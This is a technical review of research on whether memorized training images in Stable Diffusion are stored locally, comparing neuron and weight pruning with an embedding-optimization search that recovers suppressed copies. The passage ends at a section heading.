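# Whether memorization in text-to-image diffusion models is local or distributed

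## Memorized images, and what "local" can mean

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description. It starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until an image is left. Midjourney is a well-known commercial example, and Stable Diffusion is the best-known one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Most of what these models generate is new, but in rare cases a description makes them reproduce a training image, sometimes almost pixel for pixel. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the best-known attempt to extract such copies from Stable Diffusion confirmed 94, or 109 counting near-copies that the researchers recognized by eye. That attempt used about 350,000 prompts, according to Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion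 Models* (2023).

Researchers disagree about where in the network a memorized image is stored. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) reported that switching off a few neurons, or for some images a single one, stops the copying. Another 2024 method, which uses a pruning score called Wanda, had much the same effect by zeroing about one percent of the weights in certain layers. Both results suggested that memorization is local. Then, in *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) recovered the images from the pruned models by optimizing the numbers fed in place of a prompt, a procedure called DoRI. This team, which includes all five NeMo researchers, concluded that memorization is not local. A good part of the dispute depends on the meaning of "local", which can stand for at least four different claims.

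### From prompt to picture

Training begins with an image $x_0$ and its caption. The training program picks a time step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes image and noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ is a slightly grainy picture at small $t$ and close to pure noise at large $t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its weights) receives $x_t$, $t$ and $y$, a numerical version of the caption, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss is the squared error of that guess:

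$$\mathcal{L} = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\|_2^2$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this loss across a very large set of captioned images, about two billion for Stable Diffusion's first version. Because $x_t$ and $x_0$ together determine $\epsilon$ exactly, a network that could recover $x_0$ from the caption alone would have no error on that pair. Training therefore favors memorizing pairs that appear many times in the data, even though the loss has no explicit term for storing copies. Webster cites a count in which almost a third of those two billion images are near duplicates. However, the model never reproduces many of the heavily duplicated images, and the ones it does reproduce tend to have a caption that repeats along with the image.

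Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed image. A separate autoencoder compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image into an array of 16,384 numbers, $x_0$, and can convert the array back into an image.

To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network over and over. One step, in its plainest form, is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad b_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

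where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's guess at the noise in $x_t$, $b_t$ sets how much of that guess to subtract, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step; studies of memorization mostly use a deterministic one with 50 steps. The sampler also exaggerates the influence of the text. At each step it runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty string $y_\emptyset$, and replaces the predicted noise with

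$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y_\emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y_\emptyset)\big)$$

with $s$ at about 7. The name for this is classifier-free guidance, and the difference in brackets is the push that the prompt gives to the image.

A tokenizer splits the prompt into word pieces and pads or cuts the sequence to 77 positions. A text encoder, CLIP, which other researchers had trained to match pictures with captions, turns each position into a vector of 768 numbers. The result is the text embedding $y$, which has 59,136 numbers in all. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, zeroed the vectors that belong to the prompt's own words, and the memorized picture stayed largely recognizable. When they kept only those vectors, the picture collapsed. Most of the influence came from the end-of-text marker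 and the padding after it. The embedding, rather than the wording, therefore steers the model. Ordinary prompts produce only some of the possible embeddings, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can feed in the others directly.

The denoising network is a U-Net. Its "down" blocks shrink the representation of the image, a middle block processes it, and "up" blocks expand it again. It contains convolutional, self-attention and fully connected layers, but in most text-to-image models, as Hintersdorf and colleagues point out, the text gets in only through the cross-attention layers. Each of these computes queries from the hidden image representation $z_t$, and keys and values from the text:

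$$Q = z_t W_Q,\quad K = y W_K,\quad V = y W_V,\qquad \text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Every position in the image has a query, and every token has a key. The better the two match, the more of that token's value vector the layer adds at that position ($d$ is only a scaling factor). Roughly, the keys determine where a token acts, and the values determine what it contributes. In NeMo, a neuron is one output of the value map $W_V$.

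### What counts as memorized

Here a memorized image is a training image that the model reproduces closely from its caption, whatever the starting noise, and replication is the generation of such a copy. With an ordinary prompt, ten samples of starting noise give ten different pictures. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, noticed that generations from a memorized prompt instead converge on one picture, and that the push in the guidance formula is unusually large. Measured at the first denoising step for a single noise sample, that push is larger for a memorized prompt than for an ordinary one 96 percent of the time.

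In verbatim memorization, the model replicates the whole image, nearly pixel for pixel. In template memorization, it replicates a part, such as the layout or the background, while other details vary. Webster, who introduced the term "template verbatims", traced them largely to shop photographs. For example, one furniture picture appears in the training data with dozens of carpet colors, and the model reproduces the furniture but varies the carpet color. The usual deduplication misses such images, since no two files are identical, and many captions lead to many of them.

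To decide whether a generation is a copy, researchers mostly use SSCD, an existing network for detecting copied images. It turns each image into a vector, and the SSCD score of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors. A generation usually counts as a copy if its score against the training image is above 0.7. The memorization rate is the share of memorized images for which at least one of ten generations, each from different noise, scores above 0.7. Some papers use other numbers. Kim and No use a threshold of 0.5, and *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses twenty generations instead of ten.

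The score barely distinguishes template memorization from no memorization. In the unmodified model, Kowalczuk and colleagues measured an average score of 0.90 and a memorization rate of 0.98 on verbatim prompts. The figures were 0.18 and 0.07 on template prompts, against 0.17 and 0.00 for images that the model had not memorized. Scoring the foreground separately raised the template rate only to 0.14. A low rate on template images after an attempt to suppress them is therefore weak evidence that the attempt changed anything.

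In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a similar criticism of whole-image scores, which can miss a copy in one part of an image when the rest is new. They call copying that is confined to one region of an image "local memorization". This sense of "local" is unrelated to where memorization resides in the network or among its inputs, since a model could store a copied region across all its weights or an entire copied photograph in only a few.

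### One model and 500 prompts

Nearly all the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and one list of 500 prompts from LAION, the public collection of captioned web images on which it trained. Webster assembled the list by taking the two million most duplicated images, running a single denoising step on each caption, and checking the most suspicious cases against the training data. Wen and colleagues took it up, and most later work followed them. The attraction is plain enough. The weights are public, so researchers can look inside and change things; the training images are known, so they can verify a copy; and the developers had not removed duplicates, so there are copies to find. Webster's own counts show how much that last point matters:

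| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

The list of 500 prompts is less clean than it seems. Wen and colleagues describe all 500 as yielding SSCD scores above 0.7. Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and labeled a prompt verbatim if its best score passed 0.7, and template otherwise. For 16 prompts whose original image was no longer online, they decided by eye. This split gives the 112 verbatim and 388 template prompts that Kowalczuk and colleagues use. Because the template group holds every prompt not labeled verbatim, it presumably includes some that the model did not memorize in any useful sense. Kim and No note that Webster had given only 345 of the 500 prompts one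 of his three labels for copies, and had labeled just 86 of those as a match with the caption's own image. Among the rest, they found prompts that produce a copy only from particular noise, or that copy an image other than the intended one.

The target images for the listed prompts are also disappearing. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) had target images for 430 of the prompts. A copy of the reference set on Hugging Face, *Webster Memorized GT Images*, has 351 and is missing 149 because of dead links.

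Larger sets exist. For *MemBench*, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) searched for prompts that produce large guidance pushes, used reverse image search to match the generated pictures to images on the web, and had people verify the matches. They published 3,000 trigger prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for version 2, along with smaller collections for other models. Some prompts are variations on one another, so the number of separate images is lower. Kim and No (2026) filtered part of this material and added it to Webster's 86 to obtain 458 prompts that copy one image consistently. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni tried 108 stock phrases without consulting the training data, and 43 of them returned template copies, from 67 templates in all.

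The old list of 500 prompts is still in use. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) evaluates on it, and *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds 219 prompts for Stable Diffusion v2.0. *Broken Memories* (2026) does nearly the same and also tests a model deliberately fine-tuned on 200 images, each repeated 200 times. Memorization planted this way is easy to control, but Hong and colleagues doubt that results on it carry over to what a model memorizes in its original training.

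There is hardly any evidence on newer designs. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) ran the 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion v3.0, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer, and only 39 scored above 0.3. This does not show that the newer model memorizes little, because Webster chose the prompts for their effect on the old one. Kowalczuk and colleagues overstate somewhat when they write that v1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorized prompts, since MemBench offers prompts for version 2 and they themselves repeat their main test on a filtered set for v2.0. But they are right to be cautious about generalizing, because what the field knows about locality comes from one family of models from 2022.

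### Four claims under one word

The claims are about different things. An embedding is an input. A unit, or neuron, is a number the network recomputes for each input, while a weight stays the same across inputs. An edit is a change a person makes to the weights. In the table, a trigger is any text embedding that makes the model replicate a given memorized image, even if no real prompt produces that embedding.

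| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The triggers for an image lie close together among possible inputs | Triggers far from the caption's embedding and from one another |
| A few units carry the signal that calls up the image | Replication with those units off, or triggers that work through different units |
| A few weights hold the image | Replication after someone deletes those weights |
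| A small edit removes the image without other harm | Replication after the edit, or damage to other pictures |

Evidence that memorization is local in one of these senses is not evidence that it is local in another, as a toy network shows. Suppose the network's final stage has a million weights, which together draw one photograph whenever the stage receives a 1 as input. The photograph's caption activates a unit, A, which sends that 1. If A is switched off, the caption no longer produces the photograph. The signal from this caption passes through a single unit, but the image is stored across a million weights. Now suppose a second unit, B, responds to quite different inputs and feeds the same stage. The triggers are then scattered too, and any input that activates B still produces the photograph when A is off.

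Without B, switching off A prevents any input from reaching the final stage. A tiny edit is then enough, at least until somebody changes the weights again, even though storage is as spread out as before. Now suppose instead that the final stage has only ten weights, which the network also uses to draw edges in all other pictures. Storage is then very local, but deleting those weights wrecks the model.

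It helps to separate access, the route by which an input calls up an image, from storage, which is whatever in the weights lets the model draw it. Claims about triggers and units concern access, the claim about weights concerns storage, and the success of a small edit depends on both. The 2024 NeMo result from Hintersdorf and colleagues can be read as a finding about access. In the abstract, they call single neurons "responsible for memorizing particular training samples", but in the body of the paper they explain that these neurons trigger the replication and that other parts of the U-Net, such as convolutional and fully connected layers, then carry it out.

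The other distinction is between two results of an edit, suppression and removal. Suppression stops the model from replicating the image on the inputs that someone has tested. Removal leaves the model no better able to produce the image than if it had never memorized it. Requiring that the model be unable to produce the image by any means would be too strict, because a sufficiently determined search can push a model toward pictures it never saw in training. A finite batch of generations can demonstrate suppression, but removal is much harder to establish because it is a claim about every possible input. The best anyone can do is search hard for a counterexample and fail to find one.

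Whether a developer needs to suppress a memorized image or remove it depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves images through a website sees every prompt and can alter it, rescale the attention or steer the sampler away from a known copy. If people can only type text, suppression across realistic prompts may be good enough, and Kowalczuk and colleagues grant that pruning is a useful first layer of protection there. When the weights are public, users can delete the code for those defenses. Only changes to the weights remain in the file, and anyone who downloads it can enter any text embedding and compute gradients through the whole network. Kowalczuk and colleagues also consider deletion requests, such as those under the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. If a developer answers one by pruning, and the pruning only stops the caption from producing the photograph,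 the developer is still distributing the photograph in the weights.

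## Switching off neurons and weights

Pruning appeals to developers who want to release a model's weights as a remedy for memorization, because it needs no retraining and adds no computation when the model runs. Most of the evidence that memorization is local comes from how well two forms of pruning, NeMo and the Wanda method, work on the captions researchers have tried.

### How NeMo finds its neurons

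Hintersdorf and colleagues needed a quick way to tell whether the model was about to copy, because NeMo repeats that check after every change to the set of neurons it switches off. They based the check on the first denoising step. With a memorized caption, the change that the network makes at that step already has the rough structure of the training image, whatever the noise. For the $i$-th sample of noise, the change is

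$$\delta^{(i)} = \epsilon_\theta(x_T^{(i)}, T, y) - x_T^{(i)}$$

NeMo computes this for ten samples, rescales the results and compares them in pairs using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1. The highest pairwise score is the memorization score. Across 50,000 ordinary LAION captions, the mean memorization score plus one standard deviation was 0.428, and NeMo treats anything below that as not memorized.

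The search covers seven cross-attention value layers, six in the down blocks and one in the middle block. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, NeMo averages the absolute activation over the positions of the caption to get $a_i^l(y)$, and compares it with the neuron's mean $\mu_i^l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i^l$ on ordinary captions:

$$z_i^l(y) = \frac{a_i^l(y) - \mu_i^l}{\sigma_i^l}$$

The first candidates are neurons whose $z$ is more than 5 in absolute value. NeMo sets their outputs to zero and recomputes the memorization score. If the score is still above 0.428, NeMo lowers the threshold by 0.25 and repeats the test. Each time, it also adds more of the most active neurons in each layer, because some neurons that matter for memorization vary so much on ordinary captions that they never reach an extreme $z$. The loop ends when the score drops below 0.428 or the threshold reaches a preset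 minimum.

This initial selection is broad, with a median of 26.5 candidate neurons for verbatim prompts and 674.5 for template prompts. NeMo then switches the candidates in one layer back on while the others stay off. If the score remains low, those neurons were not needed, and NeMo drops them from the set. After doing this for every layer, it repeats the test on each remaining neuron. Switching off the small set that remains is enough to stop the copying. This set may not be the only one that works, or the smallest, because the outcome can depend on the order in which NeMo tests the neurons.

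### What happens when they are off

The final sets had a median of 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues then generated new images, using different noise than in the search, and compared several ways of stopping the copying. The table gives median SSCD scores.

| Change | Verbatim, against the training image | Verbatim, against the unmodified model's output | Template, against the unmodified model's output |
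|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random neurons off | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| NeMo's neurons off | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Text embedding adjusted, as in Wen and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Four random tokens added to the prompt | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The random neurons came from the same layers as NeMo's and were equal in number, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.09 is strong evidence that it matters which neurons are switched off. The new pictures still matched their captions about as well as the old ones, and they varied with the noise, as pictures from ordinary prompts do. The evidence is weaker for template prompts because their scores against the training image were already near zero, so the researchers could only show that the output had changed.

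Twenty-eight of the 112 verbatim prompts needed only one neuron switched off, and two-thirds needed five or fewer. Some neurons were involved in copying for several prompts. In the first value layer, neuron 25 was involved in copying pictures of people and neuron 221 in copying podcast covers, and together they accounted for 17 percent of the verbatim prompts. Two neurons in the third layer were involved in copying for a group of template prompts about iPhone cases.

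Switching off up to 750 of the neurons NeMo found did not significantly reduce the quality of images generated from ordinary captions. The small neuron counts also don't depend much on the settings. Across the variants of NeMo that kept the refinement stage, the median count for verbatim prompts ranged from 3 to 11. The median for template prompts was less stable, falling from 21 to 6 when the researchers ran the search with classifier-free guidance on.

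Kowalczuk and colleagues later repeated the test with the original captions and found NeMo less effective. It left a memorization rate of 0.20 on verbatim prompts, meaning that one image in five was still reproduced at least once in ten tries. A median score can miss occasional copies like these. As in the original procedure, they switched off each prompt's own neurons and then tested that prompt. The headline figures therefore come from switching off a different set of neurons for each caption, whereas a developer releasing a model would have to choose one set for all captions.

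### One percent of the weights

NeMo works on the layers where text enters the network. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, instead studied the feed-forward blocks, which process the image representation after the attention layers have mixed in the text. Each block has two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. The researchers pruned the second linear layer in each of the 16 blocks of Stable Diffusion v1.5.

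To choose the weights they borrowed Wanda, a score that other researchers had devised for shrinking language models. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $i$, and let $H_j$ be the list of unit $j$'s activations over a set of memorized captions. The score of the weight is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|H_j\|_2$$

A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is strong. For each output, Chavhan and colleagues took the top one percent of weights and kept those that scored higher with the memorized captions than with an empty prompt. Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for both, this second condition only requires hidden unit $j$ to be more active with the captions. They combined the weights selected over the first few denoising steps and permanently set them to zero. They call these weights "memorized neurons", but they are individual connections, much smaller units than the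 neurons in NeMo.

More surprisingly, Chavhan and colleagues claim that different memorized images share these weights. They drew ten groups of ten captions from the list of 500 and ran the selection separately on each group. Each selection contained less than one percent of the weights, and the selections overlapped heavily, especially in the early down blocks and in the up blocks. They then made ten pruned models, one for each group, and tested each model on the 490 captions not used to prune it. Copying dropped in all ten, to about the level that Wen and colleagues had reached by perturbing the prompt during generation. Given the same starting noise, the ten models also produced similar pictures. Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorization occupies "a potentially unique and compact subspace" of the model. A workshop version of the work has a blunter title, *Memorization is Localized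 within a Small Subspace in Diffusion Models*. "Subspace" here means a set of positions in the weight matrices, not a linear subspace.

The pruning generalizes across captions, an advance on NeMo, which needs a separate search for every prompt. Kowalczuk and colleagues later confirmed that the pruning stops the copying. They measured a memorization rate of 0.00 on verbatim prompts and an average SSCD score of 0.20, close to the 0.17 for images the model had never memorized. They did not test whether the pruning works on new captions, because they used all 500 captions to select the weights.

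Chavhan and colleagues also planted new memories by fine-tuning the model on a small image collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. They then ran an extraction attack that generates 50 images per caption and looks for groups of near-identical results. Before pruning, the attack flagged nine pictures, eight of which were genuine copies. After pruning, it flagged none. Eight copies is a small sample, and the doubts that Hong and colleagues raised about planted memories apply here too. Pruning also reduced copying in Stable Diffusion v2.0, which had memorized images during its ordinary training.

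The claim of a shared subspace for memorization lacks a control. The method selects weights by comparing memorized captions with an empty prompt, not with ordinary captions, so it can't distinguish hidden units that become more active for any text from those that respond only to memorized captions. If many of the selected weights belong to units that respond to any text, the groups would overlap heavily even if memorization had nothing to do with it. A control could run the same selection on ordinary captions, measure the overlap, and test whether pruning those weights also stops the copying. The paper reports no such comparison, and no pruning of random weights to match NeMo's random neurons. Its results show that the selected weights matter for copying, but not that they are specific to it.

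### Attention heads

A recent paper defends locality at a coarser scale. Each cross-attention layer splits its work among several heads, which compute attention separately and then combine their outputs. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared each head's attention map with the prompt, $A^c$, to its map with the empty prompt, $A^u$. Their score for a head is one minus the cosine similarity of the two maps:

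$$S = 1 - \frac{\langle A^c, A^u\rangle}{\|A^c\|\,\|A^u\|}$$

For memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 stood out with high scores, while the scores for ordinary prompts were spread more evenly. In deeper layers, the scores were similar for both kinds of prompt. This agrees with NeMo, which found most neurons for verbatim prompts in the early layers.

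Lian and colleagues then weakened or removed three heads per layer. Removing the three with the highest scores cut the SSCD score substantially, and removing the three with the lowest scores changed almost nothing. They write in their introduction that the other groups had little effect, but removing three heads at random also produced a moderate drop. They attribute this drop to random choices sometimes including high-scoring heads. That is plausible, since these layers have only eight heads each, and a random three will include at least one of the top three about four times in five. But with so few heads, the "small subset" in this ablation is more than a third of each layer's heads, which is a much weaker form of locality than four neurons.

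For each prompt, the proposed remedy finds the heads with the highest scores and subtracts the part of their output that the text added. It acts on the path from the text to the image and leaves the weights unchanged.

### What a switched-off neuron shows

If switching off a neuron stops the copying, the model needs that neuron to copy the image from that caption, but the neuron does not necessarily store the image. The NeMo paper acknowledges this distinction by attributing the job of generating the image to the convolutional and fully connected layers, and several of its results support it.

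The neurons are probably too small to hold pictures. A neuron in a value layer has 768 incoming weights, one for each number in a token's vector, while a compressed image in Stable Diffusion consists of 16,384 numbers. Yet the two neurons for people and podcast covers together account for about 19 verbatim prompts. It seems much more likely that each neuron responds to a type of caption and passes on a signal that the rest of the network turns into a particular picture.

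The size of the effect also does not show whether the neurons NeMo switches off contain the image or carry a signal. Adding four random tokens to the prompt lowers the score to 0.09, exactly as NeMo does, without removing anything from the weights. The random-neuron control shows that not every small disturbance of those layers has the same effect, but it does not distinguish between these two explanations.

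Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested the causal claim in only one direction. They turned neurons off and found that the copy disappeared. The converse test would use an unrelated caption, set the neuron to the activation it has with the memorized caption, and check whether the photograph appears. A positive result would show that the neuron can trigger the image by itself, but not that the image is stored there.

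The researchers searched only the value layers in the down and middle blocks, based on a preliminary test in which they silenced whole layers one at a time on 100 memorized prompts. Among the value layers, the first and the one in the middle block had the largest effect on copying, while the nine in the up blocks had almost none. Silencing some of the key layers also reduced copying, but the images often no longer matched the prompt. These are sensible grounds for choosing where to prune, but value layers are one of the few places where text enters the network, so a search confined to them could find only parts of the route from caption to image.

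They also tested the layers that generate the image. When they randomly switched off half the neurons in a convolutional layer of the down blocks, the model either still reproduced the training image or produced a degraded picture, and sometimes generation collapsed. They report that silencing many neurons in fully connected layers also failed to stop the copying, and they concluded that such neurons have no noticeable role in memorization. The results are equally consistent with information about an image being spread redundantly over many weights, since losing a random half of one layer would then not erase it. Such failures are weak evidence that a layer has no role, because Chavhan and colleagues stopped the copying when they used Wanda to prune selected weights in fully connected layers, rather than neurons chosen at random.

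Wanda probably did not find the storage that NeMo missed, though the idea is more plausible for Wanda because the weights it prunes are further along the path from text to picture. In that paper's best result, pruning weights selected with ten captions suppressed copies for hundreds of other captions. If each image had its own small store, deleting the stores of ten images should have left most of the others intact. The result fits better with a shared mechanism that copying depends on, perhaps whatever gives the text its unusually strong influence. All the memorized images could in principle sit in the same one percent of weights, but this is very unlikely because optimized text embeddings were later found to bring most of them back from the pruned model.

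Even as a claim about access, locality holds better for some images than for others. NeMo selected five neurons or fewer for about 30 percent of template prompts, but 50 or more for about a third. For a few prompts, most of them template ones, it selected over 100 neurons across many layers, and switching them off did not stop the copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that attention patterns also vary. The end-of-text marker typically draws more attention in verbatim memorization than it does for ordinary prompts, but in template memorization this difference disappears and several tokens have sharp peaks. The paper concludes that no fixed rule for redistributing attention would suit every memorized example.

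Some of the apparent spread may be an artifact, though. When Hintersdorf and colleagues ran NeMo on 500 ordinary prompts, it correctly found no neurons for 442 of them. For the other 58, it returned a median of 62 neurons, three times the figure for template prompts. A long list of neurons can therefore mean that there was no memorized image. The template group probably includes prompts that the model never memorized, so some of its largest counts may be false alarms. Access to true template memories may then depend on fewer neurons than the raw counts show.

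### Copies that survive in part of the picture

All these tests measure whether the whole picture still resembles the training image, so a pruned model could pass by changing the background and keeping the person in front of it. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, built a measure to catch such cases. A segmentation network separates the foreground from the background in both the generated and training images. The program then compares the whole images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds, in that order, using a multi-scale version of SSIM. The first comparison to exceed a threshold determines whether the generated image counts as a verbatim, foreground or background copy. If none does, the image does not count as a copy.

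They generated five images for each of the 500 captions, before and after pruning, and compared every one with all 498 training images they could retrieve, including those paired with other captions. Most methods eliminated over 90 percent of the verbatim copies, and most background copies also disappeared, but foreground copies persisted. These captions were ordinary ones, so even suppression in the weak sense was incomplete for the part of a picture people are most likely to care about.

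Kowalczuk and colleagues also scored the regions separately but did not find this. On the 388 template prompts, they measured a foreground memorization rate of 0.00 after NeMo and after Wanda. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the measurements differ. They used SSCD with a threshold of 0.7, which had detected foreground copies for only 14 percent of template prompts before pruning, so the drop to zero covers only the clearest cases. Their table also gives two scores for whole images, which agree for the unpruned model and for Wanda but not for NeMo. The NeMo scores are 0.23 and 0.09, with memorization rates of 0.06 and 0.00, so the two columns may describe different sets of images.

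The measure used by Di and colleagues also has weaknesses. It blanks out everything outside the region before comparing, so two pictures with small foregrounds share large empty areas, which may inflate their similarity. The program makes an exception only when the foreground fills less than three percent of the picture. Comparing each image with 498 candidates also makes an accidental match more likely. On 1,500 images the researchers labeled by hand, the underlying similarity score, with a fixed cutoff, distinguished template copies from non-copies with only 65 percent accuracy. The finding that foreground copies persist is a credible warning, but exactly how many persist is uncertain.

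NeMo in particular may also miss partial copies, because it stops searching as soon as the first denoising step looks normal. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, track copying within regions of an image using a curvature-based signal, and find that this signal becomes pronounced late in denoising. A neuron that matters mainly for one copied object might therefore have little effect on NeMo's score. Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot always separate the memorized part of a template image from the rest.

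Di and colleagues also found that a single caption could yield copies of up to 17 different training images across 20 generations, usually on a common theme such as one company's floor samples. Pruning left this pattern largely in place. They therefore sorted the 500 captions into 12 groups by similarity and, for each caption, switched off every neuron that NeMo had found for any caption in its group. This raised the average score per image from 0.74 with NeMo to 0.83, while Wanda scored 0.79. The scale gives 2 points for turning a verbatim copy into a non-copy and fewer for smaller improvements.

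The extra suppression came from neurons that NeMo had not selected for that caption, which suggests that the model can still reproduce the same pictures through neurons outside NeMo's minimal sets. Switching off neurons also lowered an automatic rating of image quality on the memorized captions, from 4.02 in the unmodified model to 3.63 with NeMo and 3.52 with the grouped version. A few captions still produced verbatim copies.

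## Searching for inputs that bring the image back

The pruning tests used captions as inputs, usually just each image's training caption. A pruned model might still produce the image from some other input. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for such inputs by optimizing the text embedding in models already pruned with NeMo or Wanda. They adapted the idea from work on concept unlearning, in which developers train a model to stop drawing something general, such as nudity, and other researchers then search for prompts that bring it back.

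Five of the six researchers had also written the NeMo paper, so they were partly testing their own method. Kowalczuk and colleagues came to state their conclusion more firmly. The July 2025 version had the subtitle "Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Is Less Local Than Assumed", and they declined to claim that the results "definitively disprove the existence of locality". In October, they changed the end of the subtitle to "Is Not Local". The median scores in the main experiment are the same in both versions, so that experiment can't explain the change. For ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they chose the title *Finding DoRI: Discovery of Retained Images in Diffusion Models*, which makes no claim about locality, but in their summary for lay readers they still write that memorized images "are spread out everywhere".

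### How the search works

DoRI uses the same loss as training but adjusts different numbers. In training, the image and caption stay fixed while the weights change. In DoRI, the weights stay frozen and the embedding changes. Let $x_{mem}$ be the memorized image and $\theta'$ the weights after pruning. The search starts from the caption's embedding, $y^{(0)} = y_{mem}$, and repeats the update

$$y^{(i+1)} = y^{(i)} - \eta\,\nabla_{y^{(i)}}\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, t, y^{(i)})\big\|_2^2$$

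Here $\eta$ is the step size and $x_t$ is $x_{mem}$ with the noise $\epsilon$ mixed in at time step $t$. At each step the program draws a new $t$ and new noise, and the pruned network predicts the noise. The program then computes how the loss would change with each of the embedding's 59,136 numbers and shifts them all in the direction that lowers it. Predicting the noise well amounts to predicting the image underneath well, so an embedding with a low loss steers the model toward that image.

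The fresh noise matters because an embedding fitted to one noise pattern might work only with that pattern. Kowalczuk and colleagues wanted embeddings that work from any noise, and also used different random seeds for the search and the test images.

The search ran for 50 steps with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and a batch size of eight. It used Adam, a common optimizer that scales the step for each number separately. The search was limited to 50 steps because a long enough search can make the model output pictures it never memorized.

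### The copies return

On the verbatim images, the search reversed almost all of NeMo's effect. After NeMo, the memorization rate was 0.20 with the original captions and 0.99 with the optimized embeddings, about the same as the unpruned model's rate with captions. For Wanda, the rate rose from 0.00 to 0.73 (0.72 in the October version). The same search on images the model had not memorized gave a rate of at most 0.02.

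The copies recovered after NeMo were as close to the training images as the unpruned model's copies, with a median SSCD score of 0.91 against 0.90. The ten pictures from each embedding were also nearly identical, so the high rate does not depend on one lucky sample in ten. The copies recovered after Wanda were less exact. Their median score of 0.76 is close enough to the 0.7 threshold that a small change in score could move many images across it.

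NeMo looks weaker here than in its own paper, even before the search. Hintersdorf and colleagues reported a median score of 0.09 after switching off the neurons, while Kowalczuk and colleagues report 0.33. The newer paper takes the highest of ten scores for each prompt and then the median across prompts, so a single close copy can give a prompt a high score. The unpruned model also scores higher in the newer paper, at 0.90 instead of 0.83. Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring, but given the rate of 0.20, the model did still produce some real copies after NeMo's pruning.

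Kowalczuk and colleagues also varied the length of the search and, in a second set of runs, started it from random Gaussian numbers instead of the caption's embedding. The table shows the memorization rate on verbatim images.

| Steps | NeMo, from caption | NeMo, from random numbers | Wanda, from caption | Wanda, from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
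| 25 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

After NeMo, a single step from the caption's embedding brought back nearly three-quarters of the images, while a single step from random numbers brought back none. The step from the caption is a small change, because Adam's first step moves each number by at most about 0.1, and the numbers in a real prompt's embedding are typically about 1 in size. That typical size follows from the average length of about 250 that Kowalczuk and colleagues measured for the whole array. The caption's embedding must therefore still have been close to one that triggers the image, even though it no longer did so reliably itself.

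One plausible explanation is that NeMo leaves most of the routes from the text into the network open. It switches off a few outputs in seven of the 16 cross-attention value layers and leaves the other nine value layers and all the key layers unchanged. A slightly different embedding could send a strong enough signal through the remaining routes to bring the image back.

Wanda was harder to get around. The first step from the caption lowered the median similarity to the training images from 0.20 to 0.11, and recovery took dozens of steps. From 50 steps onward, searches that began from random numbers did slightly better than those that began from the caption, so starting from the caption no longer helped. The difference between the methods makes sense because Wanda deletes weights that process the image representation after the text has entered. An input can't avoid those layers, so it has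 to compensate for the missing weights, and for most of the images the search found an embedding that did.

### A second model, and template images

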